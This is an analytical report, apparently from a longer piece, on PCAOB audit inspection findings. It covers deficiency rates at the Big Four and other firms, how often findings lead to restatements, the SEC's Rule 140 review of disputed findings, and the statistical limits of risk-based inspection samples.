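- Two say that PwC "did not sufficiently evaluate" something. Both concern estimates of an energy company's oil and gas reserves. PwC had questioned the company's specialists and tested past production figures, and in one case had also done some analysis. The inspectors wanted more work on assumptions that "appeared to the inspection team to be significant".
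- Four say that PwC tested a company's review of some figures without evaluating what the reviewer did to check them. Auditors could reasonably disagree about how closely they have to look at such a review.
- The other eight describe a step that PwC did not take or an accounting error that it missed. In one, PwC tested revenue under amended contracts by looking at customer payments, but every payment it tested had arrived before the amendment took effect. PwC did not evaluate whether the customers were paying for services under the new terms.

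Up to six of the 14 may be disagreements about how much work was enough, but most are harder to explain that way. All 14 come from one firm in one year. The PCAOB wrote the descriptions, and PwC's side is not public.

Another defence is that the auditors did the work but documented it badly. In Part I.A of its inspection reports, the PCAOB cites no breach of its documentation standard at any of the six largest firms, but at all six, some of the tests it calls missing may have been done and not recorded.

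### How often a finding changes the accounts or the opinion

The firms' case depends on Part I.A findings seldom showing that the accounts were wrong, and they seldom do. The table shows how many of the faulted audits at each of the six largest firms led to a restatement or a revised report on internal controls in connection with the inspection. The figures for KPMG and Grant Thornton come from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Grant Thornton LLP* (2026).

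| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | 2 of 25 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 10 |
| Deloitte | 0 of 12 | not counted | 0 of 3 |
| EY | 2 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 3 |
| Grant Thornton | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 9 |
| KPMG | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 8 |
| PwC | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 5 of 99 | 4 of 72 | 1 of 39 |

Excluding Deloitte's 2024 audits, 10 of 210 audits, or just under 5%, involved restated accounts or revised reports on controls. Four involved restated accounts and eight involved revised reports on controls. Two of these, BDO's in 2025 and one of EY's in 2024, involved both.

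A company that considers an error too minor for a restatement can fix it in a later filing. One KPMG client did this after the 2023 inspection and another after the 2024 inspection. In 2025 a Grant Thornton client added a disclosure it had left out, and a PwC client corrected an existing one. Including these four smaller corrections brings the total to 14 of 210, or about 7%.

The Center for Audit Quality uses a much smaller number, saying that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The restatement was by BDO's health care client. The 312 are all the audits inspected at the six largest firms, including 273 in which inspectors found no Part I.A deficiency. The denominator for how often a deficiency comes with wrong accounts should be the 39 audits in which they found one.

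Even one in 39 is low, and it supports the firms' narrow claim that a reader who learns an audit is in Part I.A should still expect the accounts to be right. The Center's analysis of the largest firms' 2021 inspections found no faulted audit that led to a restatement or a changed opinion. McGowan goes further and takes this as a sign of high audit quality.

The small number of restatements is compatible with both slightly careless audits and terrible ones, because most clients' accounts are right even if the auditor tests nothing. Suppose the auditors had tested nothing in all 210 faulted audits. If 3% of the accounts were materially wrong to begin with, there would still have been only about six sets of wrong accounts to find, and the inspections led to four restatements. Telling slightly careless audits from terrible ones requires a comparison with audits that passed inspection, and academics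 have made several.

The count is also likely to be too low, because the auditor does the follow-up testing and the company decides whether any error is large enough to require a restatement, and both would prefer not to find one. PwC's Issuer A shows that a faulted audit can conceal a material error that the inspection does not lead anyone to correct.

Brown has the better argument on the central question of whether an unsupported opinion is a failure in itself, but his description makes Part I.A sound more uniform than it is. Its audits range from ones like BDO's, where the auditor looked at an impossible figure and accepted it, to ones with a gap in the testing of one control or an error in one note to the accounts. "Unsupported opinion" is a fair label for the first kind but rather strong for the second.

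### Who has the last word

Inspectors raise potential deficiencies, but the board decides what goes into the final report. A firm has 30 days to respond to the draft, according to King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026). The law firm represents audit firms in these disputes, and its memo encourages them to challenge more findings, so its opinions deserve somewhat less weight.

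At this stage a firm can object for any reason, such as that the inspectors misread the file or interpreted a standard too strictly. Under *15 USC 7214*, the board then takes whatever action it considers appropriate, which can include rewriting the draft or sending the inspectors back for more work.

A firm that still disagrees can ask the SEC to review the finding. It must have objected to that finding in its response to the draft, unless the finding first appeared in the final report. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (Regulation P)* sets out the procedure in Rule 140:

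1. The firm has 30 days from receiving the final report to request a review. During that time the PCAOB cannot publish the report without the firm's written consent.
2. If the firm makes a request, the PCAOB normally redacts the disputed passages and publishes the rest when the 30 days are over.
3. The SEC has 30 days to decide whether to take the case. If it declines, the PCAOB can publish the disputed passages.
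4. If the SEC takes the case, the PCAOB has 15 days to submit its side. The SEC can also put questions to either party and allow up to seven days for an answer.
5. The SEC must finish within 75 days of taking the case, unless it extends the deadline for good cause.

Under the ordinary timetable, a dispute can keep a finding out of public view for up to 135 days after the firm receives the report.

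The SEC asks whether the PCAOB's assessment was "arbitrary and capricious, or otherwise not consistent with the purposes of the Act", not whether it would have made the same finding. Courts use the first part of this test to review decisions by federal agencies, and it is generally hard to meet. Suppose a firm tested 40 invoices and the PCAOB thought it needed 60. The firm would probably lose if it showed only that 40 was defensible. It would have a better chance if it showed that the PCAOB had ignored important evidence in the file, such as a second test of the same invoices.

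The SEC explained its choice of test in *Amendments to the Informal and Other Procedures* (2010). Congress had not specified a test, so the SEC borrowed the courts' usual one. It also wanted firms to argue their case fully before the board instead of saving it for the SEC, and it did not intend to grant reviews routinely. King & Spalding reports that two SEC officials called the test a "high hurdle" in May 2026.

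*SEC Senior Official Advises Audit Firms* (Hamilton, 2010) reports a warning from John Offenbacher of the SEC's accounting office that firms should not use the review of a disputed finding to put off considering tests they may have omitted. If an opinion lacks support, investors may be relying on it throughout the 135 days.

No court can review the SEC's decision, but the decision settles only what the PCAOB may publish, and both regulators can still take other action. The PCAOB says that including a deficiency in a report is neither a ruling that the firm did something punishable nor conclusive proof of legal liability. To punish a firm, the PCAOB has to bring a separate disciplinary case.

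### Three redacted reports

The outcomes of these reviews are secret unless the SEC decides otherwise, so outsiders can only guess at them from changes in the published reports. King & Spalding sees an increase in challenges in recent years and cites several reports, including those on GreerWalker, Mancera and TAAD, with passages marked "Redacted pending resolution" of a request for SEC review.

Some care is needed to match the facts to the firms, because the last few footnote numbers in the memo do not line up with its text. The text describes a report dated September 11, 2025 that the PCAOB had not reissued, and one dated December 22, 2025 that it had reissued with a new label. The PCAOB lists GreerWalker's report under the September date. Mancera and TAAD both have reports with the December date, but the memo's notes cite Mancera's at this point. The PCAOB (2025) release number for Mancera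 also ends in an "A", which would make sense for a reissued document. The cases therefore appear to be these:

- Mancera is a Mexican firm. The PCAOB changed the label on the hidden passage from "pending resolution" to a plain statement that it was redacted under Rule 140. King & Spalding infers that Mancera won, which seems right. If the SEC had accepted the finding, its stay on publication would have ended and the passage should have appeared.
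- GreerWalker's report still had its original label when King & Spalding wrote on July 29, 2026. If GreerWalker received the report on the date it bears, the ordinary timetable ran out in late January. King & Spalding suspects that GreerWalker won and that the PCAOB never updated the label. But the SEC may simply have extended the deadline.
- TAAD's report appears in the memo only as an example of the "pending" label. Its timetable would have run out in early May 2026, and there is no sign of the result.

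Firms do not always win these reviews. King & Spalding says that the PCAOB has reissued other reports with the hidden text restored, either because the SEC did not object to the finding or because the PCAOB had revised it on the SEC's instructions. In a notice listing new reports from April 2026, the PCAOB also announced that it had updated one report "based on an SEC determination under SEC Rule 140".

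King & Spalding suggests that firms seeking a redaction also request an order to remove every reference to the redacted text, so that clients will not know there was once a finding to ask about. This would protect a firm from suspicion over a finding that the SEC had rejected. It would also prevent anyone from counting successful appeals and make a sudden fall in the number of findings harder to interpret.

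### What the law keeps secret

The law requires less secrecy than a reader of the reports might think. It forbids the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls for the first 12 months, and permanently if the firm addresses them within that period. It also protects confidential and proprietary information. The threat of publication presumably encourages firms to fix their systems, but investors never learn about a problem that a firm fixed on time, even if it affected years of audits. The public version of a report doesn't show whether the PCAOB made any such criticisms.

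The board itself chose to hide clients' names, according to Brown, who thought the choice was a mistake. A firm does not have to tell a client's audit committee that inspectors faulted the audit, although the committee can ask. Investors cannot consider the finding when they vote. If the faulted firm audited only one subsidiary of a larger company, even the lead auditor may not find out. Researchers cannot easily check whether the companies with faulted audits later had accounting problems.

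One argument for hiding the companies' names is that a company could suffer for its auditor's mistake. Brown considered this harm negligible, because a finding does not mean that the accounts are wrong and because SEC enforcement cases often name companies with little apparent effect. He may be too optimistic, since investors who see "unsupported opinion" next to a company's name could easily overreact. He also suggested a milder option of publishing, perhaps every three years, a list of all the companies whose audits the PCAOB had inspected, without saying which audits were faulted. That would at least let outsiders study how inspectors choose audits.

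Brown similarly pointed out that the law restricts disclosure only of criticisms of a firm's quality control system and potential defects in it, so the PCAOB could describe the rest of the system. It did so in its first reports on the Big Four in 2004, then stopped because it feared that a description without the criticisms would mislead people.

The board's least visible decisions come between the draft and the final report. The law requires the PCAOB to attach the firm's response to the published report, but a firm can request confidential treatment. The PCAOB routinely agrees if the comment concerns a point that the PCAOB dropped or an error that it corrected. In PwC's 2025 report, the page for the firm's response is redacted. When a firm persuades the board to drop a finding, there is therefore no public record of it, and outsiders cannot tell how many draft findings the board drops each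 year. This matters more now that the Big Four's results have improved sharply enough to raise the question of whether they can be true, as in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

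## The deficiency rates the regulator has reported

PCAOB inspectors found a Part I.A deficiency in 23% of the public company audits they reviewed in 2025, half the rate of two years earlier. The rate at the Big Four was 8%. The table gives the rates since 2020, with the number of audits reviewed where it is known. In the table, the "six largest" are the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton.

| Inspection year | All firms | Big Four | Six largest US firms | Other US firms inspected annually | Foreign firms in global networks |
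|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% | 16% | 35% | 34% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% of 220 | 21% | 40% | 17% |
| 2022 | 40% of 710 | 26% of 215 | 30% of 270 | 51% | 31% |
| 2023 | 46% of 793 | 26% of 230 | 34% of 287 | 53% | 35% |
| 2024 | 38% of 803 | 20% of 255 | 26% of 312 | 52% | 24% |
| 2025 | 23% of 780 | 8% of 256 | 13% of 312 | 18% | 26% |

The all-firm rates up to 2022 come from the PCAOB, and the Big Four rates up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams rising audit deficiency rates are unacceptable* has the early rates for the other groups. Most of the audit counts for 2021 to 2023 come from The Trusted Professional's *Auditing*, Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB report* (2023) and the PCAOB's *Staff Update 2023 Inspection Activities*.

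Some of these figures were first reported from incomplete data. PCAOB staff estimated the 2024 all-firm rate at 39% before all the inspections were final. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives 38% from the staff's October 2026 report, along with the 2025 rates. The PCAOB initially redacted KPMG's 2022 rate, so The Wall Street Journal could average only the other three Big Four firms, which came to 24%.

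The Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, then levelled off a year before the all-firm rate peaked. It fell to 8% in 2025, compared with the 17% that the CLS Blue Sky Blog calculated from the recent trend. Across all firms, inspectors faulted roughly 125 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, but the Big Four accounted for only 30 of that reduction, or about a quarter.

The deficiency rate fell even more at the smaller firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, from 52% to 18%. This group has about eight firms, and its membership changes. Between 2023 and 2024 it lost B F Borgers and gained another firm.

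Deficiency rates are highest among firms that audit 100 or fewer issuers and are outside the global networks. Staff initially estimated these firms' combined 2024 rate at 61%. Jha reports later figures separately for US and foreign firms. The US rate fell from 53% in 2024 to 32% in 2025, and the foreign rate fell from 76% to 58%. Different firms are inspected each year, which may explain some of the decline.

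### The six largest firms

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the number of faulted audits at each of the largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
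| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The numbers behind the 2025 rates are too small to rank the Big Four. If KPMG and EY were equally likely to have any given audit faulted, and inspectors faulted 11 audits between them, a split at least as uneven as eight and three would still occur about one time in five. The gap between the Big Four and the other two firms is much too large to explain by chance.

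EY's fall from 18 faulted audits to three is also too large to be luck. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would happen less than once in a thousand times. The count doesn't show whether the change was in EY's work, the mix of audits that inspectors chose, or how strictly they judged them.

### Before 2020

The Big Four's deficiency rates fell gradually through most of the 2010s and then rose sharply at the start of the 2020s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, which reproduces a chart from the CPA Journal. Other reports from the time are consistent with this. Whitehouse (2015) quotes James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, as saying that early results for 2015 showed fewer deficiencies than in 2014. Compliance Week reports that EY's rate fell every year from 2017 to 2020 and that KPMG's improved for four straight years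 up to 2021.

Inspectors faulted 18 of the 60 PwC audits they reviewed in 2019 and only one of 52 in 2020, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases inspection results for six major firms*. PwC's rate fell from 30% to 2% in a single year, a steeper drop than EY's in 2025. It was still only 4% in 2021 but had risen to 18% by 2023. Deloitte's rate also rose, from two of 53 audits in 2020 to 12 of 56 in 2023.

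A rate of 5% at a Big Four firm is therefore less unusual than it looks beside the figures for 2022 to 2024. It is new, however, for all four firms to have low rates at once. In 2021, when PwC was at 4%, EY was at 21% and KPMG at 26%. Rates have also reversed before, so the 2025 rates may not last.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* defines the rate as the percentage of audits reviewed that have at least one Part I.A deficiency. EY's 5% therefore means that inspectors found such a deficiency in three of the 64 audits they reviewed, out of roughly 1,550 that the firm carried out. Inspectors selected most of those 64 based on risk, and in 2024 the audits selected for risk had a higher deficiency rate than those selected at random. The PCAOB also warns that results are not necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

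Inspectors read only parts of each audit, and the deficiency rate depends on how many parts they read. Suppose each area of an audit has a 10% chance of containing a serious gap, about the rate inspectors found in routine areas in 2024, and that the gaps occur independently. Inspectors who read one area per audit will fault 10% of audits. If they read three, they will fault 27%, although the audits are no worse. A firm whose clients have complicated businesses may give inspectors more areas worth reading, and so more chances to find a gap.

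The rate also depends on how serious a finding must be to count. Journal of Accountancy reports that the PCAOB expected 61% of the audits it reviewed in 2022 to have a deficiency in Part I.A or Part I.B, up from 55% in 2021. The rate for Part I.A alone in 2022 was 40%.

The all-firm average gives every reviewed audit the same weight, whether the client is worth $2 trillion or $20 million. The Big Four audit about 80% of the market value of US-listed companies, but only a third of the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025 were theirs. When inspectors examine a firm with a single public client, they review that client's audit, whereas they review about one in 25 of EY's audits each year.

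For an investor who holds the whole market, a more relevant average would weight audits by their clients' market value. In 2025 inspectors faulted 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed and about 30% of the rest. Giving the Big Four rate a weight of 80% and the other rate 20%, in line with market value, produces an average of roughly 12% instead of 23%. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 25% instead of 38%. These figures are rough because they treat the inspected audits as typical of each group and ignore differences in size among a firm's own clients. But they show that "nearly a quarter of audits fail" would be a poor description of the market by value.

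The unweighted figure suits someone considering buying shares in a small company, because the weaker auditors work mostly for small companies. Even for that person, the rate for the relevant class of audit firm would be more useful, because few firms have rates close to the average.

### The areas where audits fail

Revenue tops the PCAOB's list of problem areas nearly every year. In 2024 it was followed by inventory, business combinations, investment securities, allowances for bad loans, and long-lived assets and goodwill. The list has changed little over time. *What Are the Trends in PCAOB Inspections and the Reported Audit Deficiencies?*, an academic study of several rounds of inspections, found that problems were most frequent in revenue recognition, inventory and fair value measurements.

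Revenue has the most reported deficiencies partly because inspectors review it so often. In 2025, they reviewed revenue in 227 audits at the six largest firms and found deficiencies in 16 of them, or 7%, according to totals calculated from Ho and Flook. At KPMG, they found deficiencies in the revenue work in one of 43 audits and in the inventory work in two of 20. The large number of revenue deficiencies is therefore weak evidence that auditors are especially bad at auditing revenue.

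Firm size made more difference. Inspectors faulted audit work on revenue in eight of 185 reviews at the Big Four (4%) and in eight of 42 at BDO and Grant Thornton (19%). Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that mid-sized firms also had trouble with revenue and cash flows in the 2024 inspections.

The PCAOB's examples show what a revenue failure can involve:

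- An audit team used software to check whether recorded revenue moved in line with related figures, as it should if the sales were real. Some teams noticed that the data included items that had nothing to do with revenue, and carried on without considering what that did to the test.
- A company recorded revenue on long projects according to how much of the work was complete. The auditors did nothing to test the important assumptions behind those percentages.
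- Auditors normally write to customers to confirm what they owe. One team neither did so nor recorded why it was unnecessary.

Many of the other problem areas involve estimates. Managers choose the assumptions used to estimate the value of a newly acquired business, the loans a bank's customers will never repay, and the future cash flows that justify keeping goodwill on the books. The PCAOB suggests that auditors may anchor on the managers' number and give too much weight to evidence that agrees with it. An auditor who starts from a forecast of 8% growth and looks for support will usually find some, and may never ask whether 3% would have been just as easy to support.

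At both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, the two most common kinds of deficiency were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that the auditors used to check the accounts.

### Why so many findings concern internal controls

Internal controls have been a regular source of findings for years. *What PCAOB inspectors are focusing on in 2015* (Journal of Accountancy, 2015) lists internal control over financial reporting, estimates, and auditors' responses to the risk of misstatement as the three areas where inspectors had kept finding significant deficiencies.

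The academic study of inspection trends attributes only 11% of deficiencies to ICFR, the smallest share of any type it examined, though it found a significant increase from 2009. The share is probably low because many of the inspected audits were of small companies, whose auditors do not have to give an opinion on controls. Even in 2024, 41% of the audits that inspectors reviewed had no such opinion. Control findings make up a larger share of the total among the largest firms' clients, whose audits usually include one.

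This is partly because an auditor who gives two opinions can fail on either, and good evidence about the accounts cannot make up for weak tests of the controls.

Control tests also depend on one another. For example, if a manager reviews the allowance for bad loans each quarter, the auditor has to find out what the manager looks for and what happens when something seems wrong. The manager works from a report, so the auditor also needs to know that the report is complete, which may mean testing the computer system that produced it. A gap at any of these steps can undermine the conclusion that the review works.

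In one of the PCAOB's examples, auditors did not test the controls over a calculation that the company used in a key control. That control covered bad loans, inventory, accruals and business combinations, so the omission affected all four areas.

Another common failure is not updating control tests done before year-end. Auditors often test controls partway through the year to spread out the work, but their opinion covers the controls at year-end. The PCAOB describes a team that tested early and then did nothing further, not even asking whether the controls had changed. If the company had replaced its accounting system in November, the team would have based its opinion on tests of controls that were no longer in use.

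Deficiencies in the audit of controls can also lead to deficiencies in the audit of the accounts, because an auditor who believes a control is effective may test fewer transactions. If the auditor had no good reason to trust the control, the smaller sample may not be enough, and the inspectors can then fault both opinions.

### Brokers' auditors and foreign regulators

The PCAOB also inspects the auditors of brokers and dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. The tables above exclude these audits. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they reviewed in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). They reviewed 103 audits at 61 firms and found the most deficiencies in revenue, evaluating audit results, and journal entries, according to King & Spalding's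 *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The 66% is much higher than the 23% for public companies, but "faults" may be a broader category than Part I.A deficiencies, so the two rates should not be compared too closely.

For other countries, the best-known figures come from an annual survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR). Its members reported at least one finding in 47% of the audits they inspected in 2014, 26% in 2022, 34% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

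The IFIAR survey covers only firms in the six largest global networks, so it leaves out the small firms that raise the PCAOB's all-firm average. It also pools inspections by many regulators, each of which chooses the audits it inspects. The PCAOB is one of them, so the survey is not entirely independent of the American figures.

The nearest American equivalent to IFIAR's 35% is the 13% rate at the six largest US firms. The gap need not mean that American audits are better, because a stricter regulator or a riskier selection of audits would also produce a higher rate. The PCAOB's inspections of foreign firms in the global networks avoid part of this problem because the same regulator judges both groups. It faulted 26% of the foreign firms' audits in 2025, twice the rate at the six US firms. Some real difference between the American firms and their foreign affiliates therefore seems likely,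 although the PCAOB inspects only the affiliates' work on companies subject to US rules.

The two series have also moved in opposite directions. IFIAR's rate reached its low in 2022, when the PCAOB's was still climbing. IFIAR's rate has risen every year since, while the PCAOB's has fallen since 2023. Whatever caused the American improvement does not seem to have affected the same networks worldwide.

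## What a risk-based sample can say about all audits

The published deficiency rate covers only the audits that inspectors reviewed, and the rate among all audits could be much higher or much lower. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, which should raise the published rate. They also read only part of each file, which lowers the rate because they miss any deficiencies in the rest.

An invented example shows how large these effects could be. Suppose a firm audits 100 difficult clients and 900 ordinary ones, and 30% of the difficult audits and 5% of the ordinary ones have unsupported opinions. The rate across all 1,000 audits is 7.5%. If inspectors review 48 of the difficult audits and 12 chosen at random from the full list, they should fault about 15 of the 60. The published rate would then be 25%, more than three times the rate for the whole firm.

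Inspectors who read only part of each file can also miss many deficient audits. If every audit has six important areas, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious gap, inspectors who read three of them will fault 27% of audits, although about 47% have a serious gap.

The PCAOB warns that an inspection report provides no assurance about work it does not describe. The PCAOB does not estimate how much the published rate differs from the rate among all audits, but its reports on the six largest firms contain enough data to begin estimating the effect of selection.

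### Findings by selection method

For each of these firms, the PCAOB publishes how many audits it selected by each method and how many of the faulted audits it selected "using risk-based criteria". The table combines these figures from the reports on all six firms, including the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026). "Other" covers both random and target-team selections.

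| Firm | 2023 risk-based | 2023 other | 2024 risk-based | 2024 other | 2025 risk-based | 2025 other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 42 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 48 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 16 |
| EY | 19 of 43 | 3 of 16 | 17 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 16 |
| KPMG | 11 of 43 | 4 of 15 | 12 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 8 of 48 | 0 of 16 |
| PwC | 8 of 43 | 2 of 14 | 7 of 48 | 3 of 16 | 5 of 48 | 1 of 16 |
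| BDO | 19 of 22 | 6 of 7 | 17 of 22 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 20 | 2 of 8 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 7 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 79 of 213 (37%) | 20 of 74 (27%) | 72 of 234 (31%) | 9 of 78 (12%) | 36 of 234 (15%) | 3 of 78 (4%) |

In 2024 and 2025, risk-based selections had a much higher deficiency rate than other selections, as expected. The gap in 2023 was small enough to be due to chance. That year, both rates were 21% at Deloitte and 86% at BDO, and at KPMG they were 26% and 27%. At PwC in 2024, risk-based selections had a slightly lower deficiency rate than the rest.

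Choosing risky audits does not always raise the deficiency rate by much. One possible reason is that inspectors mainly look for clients whose accounts might be wrong, rather than for weak auditing. A firm may put its best people on a client with complicated accounts and a less experienced team on a simple one. Firms may also prepare the files they expect inspectors to choose. Ho reports that Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, said that when firms like EY, where he used to work, list the riskier clients that might be inspected, "they send an army of people out there to review their workpapers". If that preparation works, the files inspectors pick for risk are in better shape than equally risky files they don't pick.

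The table assumes that target-team audits don't count as risk-based, and the PCAOB's wording does not settle this. Its reports list target-team selections separately from risk-based ones. But they describe only two methods of selection, risk-based and random, and they say that the target team works on "areas of current audit risk". The phrase "risk-based criteria" could therefore cover the team's audits too. The counts do not help, because both readings are arithmetically possible for every firm in every year. The totals under each reading are:

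| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If target-team audits are not risk-based** | | | |
| Risk-based | 37% | 31% | 15% |
| Random and target team | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| **If target-team audits are risk-based** | | | |
| Risk-based and target team | 33% | 28% | 14% |
| Random only | 39% | 15% | 5% |

Whether target-team audits count as risk-based makes little difference for 2024 and 2025, but for 2023 it determines which group did worse. If they do count, inspectors faulted random selections, including all six at BDO, slightly more often than the rest. If they don't, some of the 20 faulted audits in the "other" column may have been the target team's, and the share of random selections faulted could have been as low as 10%.

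Under either reading, inspectors faulted at most three of the 59 random selections in 2025, or 5%, compared with 13% of all the audits they reviewed at the six firms. This difference is the best available evidence that the headline rate for 2025 overstates how often inspectors would fault these firms' ordinary audits.

Other inspections may include no randomly selected audits for comparison. The PCAOB's *2024 Inspection* (2026) of BDO's British firm covered three audits, and the PCAOB describes their selection only as risk-based.

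### How much a few random audits can show

Inspectors found no Part I.A deficiencies in the 24 audits they selected at random at EY and Deloitte in 2025. This is evidence in the two firms' favor, though weaker than it appears.

If a share *p* of the firms' audits would fail inspection, the chance that 24 random ones all pass is (1 − *p*)^24. With *p* at 5%, the chance is 29%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. It drops to 5% when *p* is about 12%. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound, and it comes from solving the expression for *p*:

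upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 12%

A true rate of 12% is therefore just about compatible with 24 clean audits. The bound falls slowly as the sample grows:

| Random audits with no deficiency found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 12 (EY alone in 2025) | 22% |
| 24 (EY and Deloitte) | 12% |
| 41 (EY, Deloitte, KPMG and Grant Thornton) | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For the rows that combine firms, the bound applies to the firms' average rate, so an individual firm could be worse. The calculation also assumes that every client has the same chance of random selection.

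These small samples make it hard to work out a rate for a whole firm. In 2024, inspectors faulted 18 of 64 EY audits, or 28%. Seventeen of the 18 were risk-based selections. If the other was a random selection, inspectors faulted one of 12 random selections, or 8%. At that rate, about 125 of the roughly 1,500 audits not selected for risk would also have failed. Adding the 17 gives 142 of about 1,550, or 9%, which is a third of the published rate.

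But one in 12 is a very rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%, and the resulting rate for the whole firm could be anywhere from about 1% to 38%, a range that includes the published 28%. If the eighteenth audit was a target-team selection instead, the central estimate drops from 9% to about 1%. The published figures for EY in 2024 are therefore not enough to determine whether 28% is far too high for the firm as a whole or roughly right.

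The PCAOB also selects too few audits at random to track changes from year to year. If all nine of the "other" audits that inspectors faulted in 2024 and all three in 2025 were random selections, the share of random selections faulted fell from 15% to 5%. A change at least that large, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight. To reliably detect a fall from 20% to 10% at a single firm, the PCAOB would need to select around 200 of its audits at random each year, compared with the 12 it now selects at each of the Big Four.

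### Missed deficiencies and false findings

A perfectly random sample would still give the wrong answer if inspectors missed some deficient audits or faulted some sound ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their correction works here too. It needs two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of deficient audits that inspectors fault. They may miss the others because they did not read the relevant area, because the work papers concealed the problem, or because they misjudged it.
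- **Specificity** is the share of sound audits that inspectors pass.

The observed rate combines the deficient audits that inspectors catch with the sound audits that they wrongly fault:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the observed rate is 20%, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%. The true rate is then 0.15 / 0.55, or 27%. Out of 1,000 audits, 273 would be deficient, and inspectors would catch 164 of them. They would also wrongly fault 36 of the 727 sound audits, for a total of 200 faulted audits.

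A sensitivity of 60% is plausible. In the earlier example of an audit with six areas, inspectors who read three would catch 58% of the deficient audits even if they judged everything they read correctly. Real inspectors choose the areas most likely to have problems, which should raise the figure, but they also depend on the auditor's own records, which lowers it.

In a May 2026 comment letter to the PCAOB, Ernst & Young (2026) argued that some findings are false. It complained that inspectors differ from one another, and from year to year, in how much evidence they consider enough. It also said it had seen Part I.A findings where it was "not clear that an audit opinion was not supported" once other relevant factors were taken into account. The firm gives no count and has an obvious interest in the matter. Each finding must also pass several layers of review before publication, which should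 remove many mistakes, but there is no published estimate of the share that remain.

That share matters more as the observed rate falls. The next table applies the correction to a few rates, keeping the hypothetical sensitivity at 60%:

| Observed rate | True rate if inspectors fault 5% of sound audits | True rate if they fault none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 13% | 15% | 22% |
| 8% | 5% | 13% |
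| 5% | 0% | 8% |

The 8% row shows the Big Four's rate in 2025. The true rate among the audits inspectors reviewed would be 5% if they wrongly fault one sound audit in 20, and 13% if they wrongly fault none. At an observed rate of 5%, every finding could be a mistake. A few false findings made little difference to the estimated rate when inspectors were faulting a quarter of Big Four audits, but now they could change it substantially.

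The PCAOB could learn something about both numbers by having a second team of inspectors review some of the same audits without seeing the first team's conclusions. Frequent disagreement would mean at least one team was often wrong. The exercise would miss problems that neither team could detect from the work papers, so it would still tend to overstate sensitivity.

### The case for more random selection

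PCAOB officials have long known about the selection problem. In December 2015 James Doty, then chairman, asked whether "some randomization" could help the board judge how pervasive deficiencies were (Whitehouse 2015). The following May, board member Jeanette Franzel told a conference at Baruch College that the board was exploring more random selection of audits and audit areas (Whitehouse 2016).

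Franzel said that choosing audits on a broader basis could show how firms' quality controls work across a wider range of audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The accountants' association MACPA reports her saying that it could also help the board assess whether firms follow the standards in work outside its usual risk-based selections. She also said it could make inspections harder to predict. CFO magazine noted at the time that there was no evidence firms could predict them, although Logothetis's remark about the army of reviewers suggests that they can at least make useful guesses.

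By the end of 2016, the PCAOB was inspecting about 50 audits a year at each of the largest firms and planned to choose some of them at random from 2017. Its head of inspections described the plan in a speech, *Guided by a Mission*. The PCAOB's economists were helping to design it, and the aim was to "draw an overall conclusion about audit quality and trends".

Inspectors had already been reviewing some audits that did not meet their risk criteria. In some cases the deficiencies were similar to those in risky audits, and in others they "differed in a meaningful way". The results varied by firm and year, much as they do in the table for 2023 to 2025. The head of inspections also found these reviews useful because they could reveal risks that the criteria had left out.

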